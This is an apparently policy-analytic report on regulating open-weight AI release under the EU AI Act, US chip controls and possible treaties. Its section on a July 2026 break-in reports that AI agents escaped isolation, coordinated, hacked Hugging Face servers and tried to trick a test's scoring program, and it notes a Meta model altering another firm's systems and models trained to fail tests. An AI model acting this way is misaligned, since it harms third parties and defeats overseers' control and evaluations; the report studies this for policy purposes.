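The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Giving a model away still counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They are not legally binding, but they show what it is likely to enforce.

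According to the European Commission (2025), a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer, not the repository, is then the provider, so when Moonshot publishes a model on Hugging Face, the provider's duties fall on Moonshot.

A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

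Open-source models get a partial exemption. Their providers do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission reasons that published weights reveal little about their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The guidelines rule out licences that require a separate agreement once a user passes a certain size. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably does not qualify because its licence has such a clause, though GLM-5.2's MIT licence does not.

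A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption whatever its licence. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot use the model's safeguards as grounds for removing it from the category.

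The EU's computing threshold for its strictest category is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, exceed the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built R1, falls below it. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model can therefore alarm US officials and still fall outside the EU's strictest category, unless the Commission designates it individually. Zhang Ying gives the limit as 70 billion weights, but the number of weights alone does not determine whether a model reaches the threshold. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and also fall below it.

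The rules are looser for people who modify a published model. They become providers only if they significantly change its generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁴, or twice what DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so someone who does it would not count as a provider under this test, even though the change may be dangerous.

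### Developers that exclude Europe

The guidelines also let a developer avoid these duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU, including in other companies' products. If an American developer does this and another company still sells a product containing the model in the EU, that company becomes the provider. Without the exclusion, the Commission normally treats the American developer as the provider, even if it supplied the model outside the EU.

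Meta's EU exclusion for its multimodal Llama models still lets Europeans use products that others have built on those models, so it may be too narrow to shift the provider's duties away from Meta. A developer that publishes under the MIT licence excludes nobody and therefore remains the provider.

A full exclusion could leave a European start-up responsible for documenting a model it did not train. The start-up could hardly summarise the training content if the developer had kept it secret. Careful start-ups would choose another model, though careless ones might use the excluded model anyway. The developer would avoid these duties in either case.

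### Who complies

The Commission lets providers of general-purpose models show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Several signatories, including OpenAI and Mistral, publish weights. Providers can legally refuse to sign, but they must then prove their compliance another way and can expect more questions.

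Signatories to the safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU's system comes to limiting open release. The chapter also waives its security commitments for any model weaker than one whose weights are already public. A release in China can therefore loosen the European code's requirements for an American company, as it could have loosened those of the Biden administration's rule on exporting weights.

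There is less evidence about Chinese developers. Zhang Ying found none among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The only Chinese company Zhang's article names is Lenovo, which mainly makes computers. The labelling duties apply whether or not a company signs, so not signing does not prove that a company is breaking the law. Zhang also thinks that pursuing the European market could get Chinese developers into trouble with China's export controls.

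### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider with little European revenue could therefore face a large fine, but the fine would be harder to collect from a company with no property in Europe.

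The Commission began by asking for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. The second set went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

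The Commission did not name the recipients at first, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview carried by Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She put the number of recipients at about ten for safety and about twenty for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's figure of more than thirty for copyright alone may be the total for both.

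The names of the Chinese companies that received requests, and their answers, are not public. Those answers would be the best test so far of whether the EU can influence an open-weight developer in China. A company that answers fully probably values its European business or its reputation there. If a company ignores the request, the Commission would have to decide whether to impose a fine it might never collect.

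*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go beyond requests for information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had reported criticism within the EU that enforcement was too slow and under-resourced.

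Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the act could lead to close scrutiny of closed models and little oversight of equally capable open-weight ones. The follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with that warning, although serious incidents at both companies may also explain them.

### The prediction of 2022

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) while the AI Act was still a draft. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the act. They thought the *de facto* effect especially likely among large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, the act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education.

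Nobody can yet test whether the duties for high-risk systems spread abroad, because the EU has postponed them. The rules for general-purpose models offer some early evidence. Several large American developers signed the code, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the act. The victim was an American company, so EU law seems to have affected how OpenAI handled an incident outside Europe. But these companies already tested their strongest models before the act applied, and signing the code does not show that a company changed its practices outside the EU.

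Other governments' laws provide mixed evidence. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found strong signs of European influence on privacy law around the world. ITIF, an American think tank, opposes this influence, so it has no reason to welcome the finding, but it does have reason to stress the influence's reach. For AI, the closest case may be South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Much like the EU's AI Act, it adds duties for high-impact uses and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Neither law prohibits open release.

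The 2022 prediction therefore looks most plausible for companies that sell access in Europe. As far as public evidence shows, the EU has so far had little effect on how open-weight developers without European customers behave.

### The race to the bottom as a game

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from debates about American company law, in which critics accused states of loosening their rules so that businesses would incorporate there. Delaware attracted the most large companies, and scholars still disagree about whether its law is bad for shareholders.

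Suppose that only countries A and B can build a certain model. If one or both allow its release, each country suffers 0.4 units of harm. A country that allows release alone gains 0.6 units of business. If both allow it, each gains 0.2 units. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B forbids release | B allows release |
|---|---|---|
| **A forbids release** | 0, 0 | −0.4, +0.2 |
| **A allows release** | +0.2, −0.4 | −0.2, −0.2 |

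If B forbids release, A gains 0.2 by allowing it and nothing by forbidding it. If B allows release, A loses 0.2 by allowing it and 0.4 by forbidding it. A does better by allowing release whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up at −0.2, although both would have got 0 if both had forbidden it. A promise to forbid release would not solve this by itself, because each country would gain by breaking it.

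In the earlier example of competitive loosening, a country gained only 0.3 by allowing release alone, so it would loosen its rules only if it feared the other country would. With that figure, a government does better by allowing release if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Good information about the rival's plans might prevent such loosening.

Open weights reduce one of the usual rewards for loosening rules. A country may have to let a foreign bank in to get its services, but its companies can download a foreign model without any change to the country's own release rule. If the country allows release, it gains only the benefits of having the developer at home, such as jobs, tax revenue and influence. If the gain from releasing alone fell below 0.4, the two countries would move from the first game to the second.

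### The EU's delay and the American states

The EU's 2026 decision to postpone its high-risk duties looks at first like an example of countries competing to loosen their rules. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It moved the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

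The law's official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. There may be other reasons, since the Commission also promoted its wider simplification programme as a way to make European companies more competitive. But a badly designed hiring tool mostly harms people in the country that allows it, so countries face different incentives than they do with a published model. The delay also didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission gained the power to enforce six days later. The law also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

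The United States is a better example of competitive loosening, because officials there openly cited rivalry as a reason. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the order described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. This doesn't prove that rivalry motivated the order, since an administration that dislikes regulation would find China a useful argument anyway.

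Some American states tightened their rules despite this pressure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

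SB 53 treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so it covers published weights, but it does not forbid release or require approval. The largest Chinese training runs fall well below the law's compute threshold, so it mainly affects American developers.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have blocked an open release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

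The two state laws do not fit a simple race to the bottom. California regulated AI even though it is home to many leading developers and had good reason to fear losing them. New York could have tried to attract those developers by leaving AI unregulated, but it adopted similar rules. One explanation is that a company gains little by moving, since such a law can apply to developers that serve the state's residents from elsewhere. New York's changes may also show that legislators find it easiest to agree on rules that companies already follow in another state.

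### Separating competition from shared causes

Two countries can loosen their rules at the same time without competing. The same companies may have lobbied both, or both governments may have read the same reassuring study. China, France, the UAE and the United States all permit open-weight release, but each has its own reasons, so their similar policies are weak evidence that they are competing to loosen their rules.

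If one country loosened its rules because of another, we would expect it to have acted after the other did, and mostly on rules that could drive companies away. We would also expect it to be more willing to tighten them when the other does. American support for open models partly fits this pattern, since the AI Action Plan came six months after DeepSeek's success and cited foreign competition. China's proposed export controls fit poorly, because Beijing moved towards tighter control while Washington was still promoting open models.

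Governments also put direct pressure on one another. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. If the Commission enforced the AI Act gently because it feared tariffs, European rules would become looser in practice, and European companies might gain nothing from it.

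A shared cause can also lead countries to tighten their rules. Virkkunen told TVN24 that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds, because without safeguards they risk very serious incidents. By that reasoning, a series of attacks could lead several governments to restrict dangerous releases even if none of them copied the EU.

China's final export catalogue may help distinguish between these explanations. If it limits open release and the United States then becomes more willing to do the same, that would suggest fear of falling behind China had kept American policy permissive.

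## Agreements and chip controls as ways to bind other countries

A government that fears a foreign release has to act before the weights are public. It can negotiate a common rule with the other countries able to develop such models, limit their developers' access to computing power, or use trade sanctions and payments to make permissive rules less attractive. Any government can propose a treaty, but only the United States and a few allies that make chips or chip-making equipment can restrict the supply of advanced chips.

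### An agreement among a few countries

An agreement on release would need few members, because only countries with developers near the frontier affect how strong the best open-weight model is. In late 2026 these are mainly China, the United States and France, and France would probably act through the EU. The UAE could join once its developers are closer to the frontier.

A short list of members matters because restraint fails if any one of them lets out a forbidden model. If each has a 5% chance per year of doing so, the chance that none does over three years is 63% with three members and 21% with ten.

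If a country breaks a tariff agreement, its partners can restore their own tariffs and limit the damage. If China broke an agreement on open-weight AI by letting Moonshot publish a forbidden model, the other members could punish China, but everyone would still have the weights. A breach by a country with weaker developers would do less harm.

Members would also have to be able to keep their promises. The Chinese government can order a company not to publish a model's weights, but an American president might sign an agreement and then lose in court, because no judge has yet decided whether weights are protected speech.

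### What the members would check

Anyone can see when a model appears on Hugging Face, but by then it is too late to stop the release. Members of an agreement would therefore need notice of each intended release, perhaps sixty days ahead. A government could still cheat by letting a developer "leak" a model. Investigators could trace the leaked model to the developer by comparing its answers with those of the developer's paid service, but they would struggle to prove the leak was deliberate.

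Test results are harder to check. A developer could submit a weaker version of the model or train it to fail the known tests. Inspectors could run unannounced tests on the developer's servers and record a hash of the weights, so they could later check whether the published file was the one they tested. They would also need to fine-tune the model to learn what it can do without its refusals. China and the United States would both worry about foreign inspectors learning how their best models work, and the tests might reveal which attacks a government fears most.

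Knowing about large training runs would give members an earlier warning. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest Chinese ones, would take around 6,500 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, running at 40% of their peak speed. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 9 megawatts. The operator of a large data centre could easily hide that load among its other work.

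Outsiders can estimate the total computing power of a site. Epoch AI put a Huawei facility in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Members of an agreement would need operators' records or inspections to learn what the chips were doing. An undeclared training run would not by itself make a model public, so an agreement on release could still work with some gaps in monitoring, though members would have less warning of a release.

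### A minimum-participation clause

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, needed at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. A similar clause for model weights would have to require every country able to produce them, because a single one outside the agreement could supply everyone.

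Such a clause removes the risk of being the only country to hold back. In the earlier two-country example, a country that forbids release alone loses 0.4 while its rival profits. With the clause, its ban takes effect only when the rival joins. This is enough if each country prefers not to release as long as the other doesn't, as when releasing alone brings a gain of only 0.3 against 0.4 of harm.

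With a gain of 0.6, either country still comes out 0.2 ahead on the first model if it breaks the agreement. But if its rival then allows releases too, both countries lose 0.2 on every later model, whereas they would have lost nothing under the agreement. The prospect of many later models can therefore keep both countries in the agreement, unless a government expects one release to be so valuable that later ones hardly matter.

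Requiring everyone to join also gives each country a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not. An agreement on model weights could name only three or four countries as members, but it would need a way to add others as their developers improved.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans on 10 November. The two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

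Neither the incident channel nor the exchange on testing commits a country to stop the release of a model that fails its tests. The incident channel helps after something has gone wrong. The exchange on testing is closer to what a release agreement would need, because two governments that use similar tests can at least argue about the same results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the regional summit there, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

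The clearest result was the two presidents' agreement, as Bessent described it afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety management but does not explain what the guardrails are. Neither account mentions a limit on open weights. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

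### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the companies that supply computing power to Chinese developers. Since 2022 American export controls have made it hard to ship the best AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

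The rule also binds data-centre operators. According to National Law Review, an operator may need permission for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve such a company. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American firms. The Commerce Department will judge applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many would take about two years to train a model that requires 2 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers. They could finish smaller jobs much sooner, including some of the post-training used to improve an existing model.

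The rule adds together data centres that share a workload, so it would probably catch a company that rented just under the limit from each of several suppliers and spread one training run across their sites.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The US government considers these countries unusually likely to let chips reach prohibited users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the UAE need a licence too, except in transactions among preapproved entities. This licence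 requirement could let Washington attach conditions to Emirati releases.

### From fewer chips to later releases

With fewer chips, a developer can run fewer experiments and must train its next model more slowly or make it smaller. Any open-weight model it releases is then later or weaker. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. In November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free more chips for training.

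Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times reports that the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is weak evidence for the effect of chip limits, because one of the newspaper's sources attributes part of the existing delay to American companies' defences against distillation.

Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese laboratories' remote access. Some laboratories are looking for data centres in Europe and the United States through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties, but people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that clusters large enough to train a new model are hard to find. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, which may partly reflect lost Chinese demand.

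Smuggling has supplied several large clusters in China, some with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, though the same report calls these clusters far from sufficient. On 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven companies in Southeast Asia because they might divert chips. One is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting any, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

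Chinese-made chips are a more lasting way around the controls. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, well short of demand. American restrictions on chip-making equipment limit how fast it can expand. Even so, DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 is competitive, American chip limits will have less influence on when Chinese developers release their models.

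The controls may speed up that change. In Pak's radio report *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, the economist Haishi Li says the controls give Chinese chip makers the whole Chinese market. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term, but that the industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

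Developers can also do more with the chips they have. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times as large, though fewer weights do not always mean less computation in training. If a developer loses three-quarters of its chips, but better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, it reaches that ability sixteen months late. Chip limits can therefore delay a fixed level of ability even when efficiency improves quickly, but they cannot prevent it for ever.

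The time gained also depends on other developers. By Raschka's figures, ending all Chinese releases might add only about three months, because an American open-weight model is about that far behind the best Chinese one. To gain more time, Washington would also have to restrict American releases, but in September Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open models to compete with China (Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

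### Sanctions over distillation

The United States has threatened to sanction Chinese developers for allegedly copying American models. On 21 July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent threatened laboratories that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. They backed off after the technology industry objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

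The US government had already held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June to avoid friction with Beijing, although a panel of several agencies had approved the listings (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The November listings concerned chips, and as of early December there were no reports that Washington had listed a developer over distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's improvement.

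Fedasiuk favours sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, such as hiding who is using an American model in order to copy it, but opposes punishing distillation itself, which all AI laboratories practise. Such sanctions would give Chinese companies a reason to stop the deception, but a company that built a strong model without deception could still publish the weights without penalty. To discourage dangerous releases, a government would have to impose sanctions for the releases themselves.

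Sanctions could also make a developer more willing to publish. Moonshot hopes to earn money from companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it could no longer take payment from American customers, it would have less revenue to lose from a freer licence and might choose one to keep its influence.

### Paying a country to hold back

In the earlier example with five capable countries, a release is worth 0.6 to the country that permits it, and each of the others loses 0.4. If each of the four gave that country benefits worth 0.2 to forbid the release, it would gain 0.8 instead of 0.6, and they would each lose 0.2 instead of 0.4. The benefits could be money, lower tariffs or access to chips. The Montreal Protocol uses both rewards and penalties. It has a fund that helps poorer members replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and it limits trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

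Payments work less well when all five countries want to publish. Each would have to be paid at least 0.6 to hold back, but the money would have to come from the other four, who would also need to be paid. A credible penalty avoids this problem because no country has to bear it if everyone complies. Payments also give a government a reason to threaten a release it never intended to permit.

### Speed, durability and backlash

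| Route | When it could affect releases | What could end it | How it could encourage release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Probably after years of negotiation | One capable country refuses or withdraws | Developers publish before it takes effect |
| Chip limits | After some months, when the next large models are due | Domestic chips, a court ruling or a trade deal | Developers short of chips let others run their models |
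| Sanctions | Within days for customers, later for new models | A trade deal or a new administration | Developers have fewer foreign sales to protect |
| Payments | Once governments agree on terms | The payments stop | Governments threaten releases to be paid |

Chip limits have the best evidence of slowing developers down, but they affect a company whether or not it publishes its weights. They may even encourage publication, since developers short of chips rely more on others to host their models. Moonshot, for example, suspended new subscriptions shortly after launching K3. The American rule may also be fragile. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of division within the government. BIS had also previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service.

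Only an agreement or a payment tied to publication would give Beijing a direct reason to stop a dangerous release. Chip controls can make such an agreement harder to reach. The chip rule came out days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But officials decide licences case by case, so they could also offer China access to chips if it limits publication of the most dangerous models. That offer will be worth less to Beijing once Huawei's chips can train models as strong as those trained on Nvidia's.

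## Whether release should be regulated more strictly than training

A government can regulate a powerful model when a company trains it, when the company publishes its weights, or at both points. A training rule might require the developer to report a large training run, guard the weights against theft and isolate the model during tests. It could cover every developer of a powerful model, including those that only sell access. A release rule would set conditions for publishing the weights, so it would affect only developers that want to publish them.

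### Why a mistaken release is harder to correct

A developer that discovers after training that its model is dangerous can keep the weights private, train the model further or delete it. It has no such options for copies that other people hold, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional".

Open weights cannot be recalled, which favours caution before release. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 5% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.45 units on average. Suppose also that six months of closed use would reveal whether the model is harmful, but would forfeit a fifth of the benefit. Waiting is then worth 0.76 units, because the developer would never publish the harmful model. If the developer could instead recall a bad release after only a tenth of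 the harm, publishing now would be worth 0.90 units and there would be no reason to wait.

Waiting is useful in this example only because the developer learns from it. A delay during which nobody tests the model or prepares defences would just lose part of the benefit.

Publication also makes the model available to many kinds of people. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled individual developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. A company that sells access can try to exclude some of these groups, but anyone can download a published model, and the developer can no longer monitor what they do with it.

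People in other countries have no say in the decision to release a model's weights. Training a model in Beijing or California puts people in Peru at little risk while the developer keeps control of it. Publishing the weights exposes them to attackers who use the model, although it also lets them use the model themselves.

### Dangers that arise before release

A thief who steals a closed model's weights has the same files a public release would provide. The risk that stolen weights become public grows with the number of valuable models. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone will steal and publish any given leading model's weights, the chance of this happening to at least one of five models is 23% a year. Many thieves would probably keep the weights to themselves. A government that stole a rival's model, for example, would gain little by giving it to everyone else.

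Developers use models internally to write software or run experiments before releasing them. They never release some models, so a rule that applied only at release would never cover those. Testers also often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, so the model may be more dangerous in the laboratory than it will ever be as a commercial service.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

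OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in. OpenAI was running experiments with many copies working as agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task step by step with software tools. In many of these experiments, it had given the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another.

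OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 12 May, during training, an agent left a message for others on an internal system, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

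In July the agents were working on a hacking test with 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began to look for help outside the test. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers, and took login details and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

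OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary of the report published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common purpose in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, they gained nothing from this because its version of the program did not make the check they were trying to get around.

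The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They did not examine how well its safeguards worked or how far the agents had compromised other systems, so the public account of those matters comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest planned training run and paused part of the training of models intended for customers. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the work.

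OpenAI chose these measures itself. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such behaviour, which could take weeks or months. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

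The break-in is strong evidence against regulating release alone, because it harmed another company even though nobody had published the model. But OpenAI could stop the agents and restrict access to the weights, which it could not have done if other people had their own copies.

OpenAI's later tests also suggest that the software around a model matters a lot. In the same hacking test, the model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Downloaded weights don't include the instructions, the supporting software or the monitoring.

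Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. OpenAI's hundredfold figure gives some reason to think open release could make it worse if people who run open-weight models use weaker safeguards, but the figure comes from one company's study of one model.

### What each kind of rule can prevent

MacCarthy describes another testing accident besides the one that harmed Hugging Face. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish the next version's weights was no reason to test that version less. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the voluntary US safety review nevertheless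 exempted American open-weight models.

Requiring developers of open and closed models to meet the same duties before release would reduce accidents like those at OpenAI and Meta, but it would not address misuse of published copies. A government can best limit that misuse by setting an extra condition on publication.

| Danger | What a training rule can do | What a release rule can do |
|---|---|---|
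| Agents break out during a test | Require isolation and monitoring | Nothing, because the model is unpublished |
| Someone steals the weights | Require better security | Nothing |
| Staff misuse an internal model | Require access controls and records | Nothing |
| Someone misuses a published copy | Limit what developers train | Block or delay publication |
| Someone removes a published model's safeguards | Require filtering of dangerous training data | Require tests with the safeguards removed |

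The two kinds of rule overlap in the last row. Filtering works only before training, and techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model are unreliable. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading techniques. A developer that considers release only after training may therefore have lost its best safeguard.

### Whether a release rule favours closed developers

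A rule on release alone would not restrict a closed developer, which could train the same model, sell access to it and face less competition from free open-weight models. Buytaert warns in *Responsibility follows control* that if only the largest laboratories can satisfy the rules, the rules could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Such rules could also leave organisations dependent on a few suppliers whose systems they cannot inspect.

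Many companies have a financial interest in avoiding that outcome. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The objection is also political, because if only a few companies hold the strongest models, they and their governments decide who may use them and on what terms. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding such models may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts from many countries agree to it.

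Open release does not always spread power. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) points out that large technology companies can use openness to entrench themselves. For example, a company funded by advertising can give a model away, while a start-up that depends on selling models cannot match the price.

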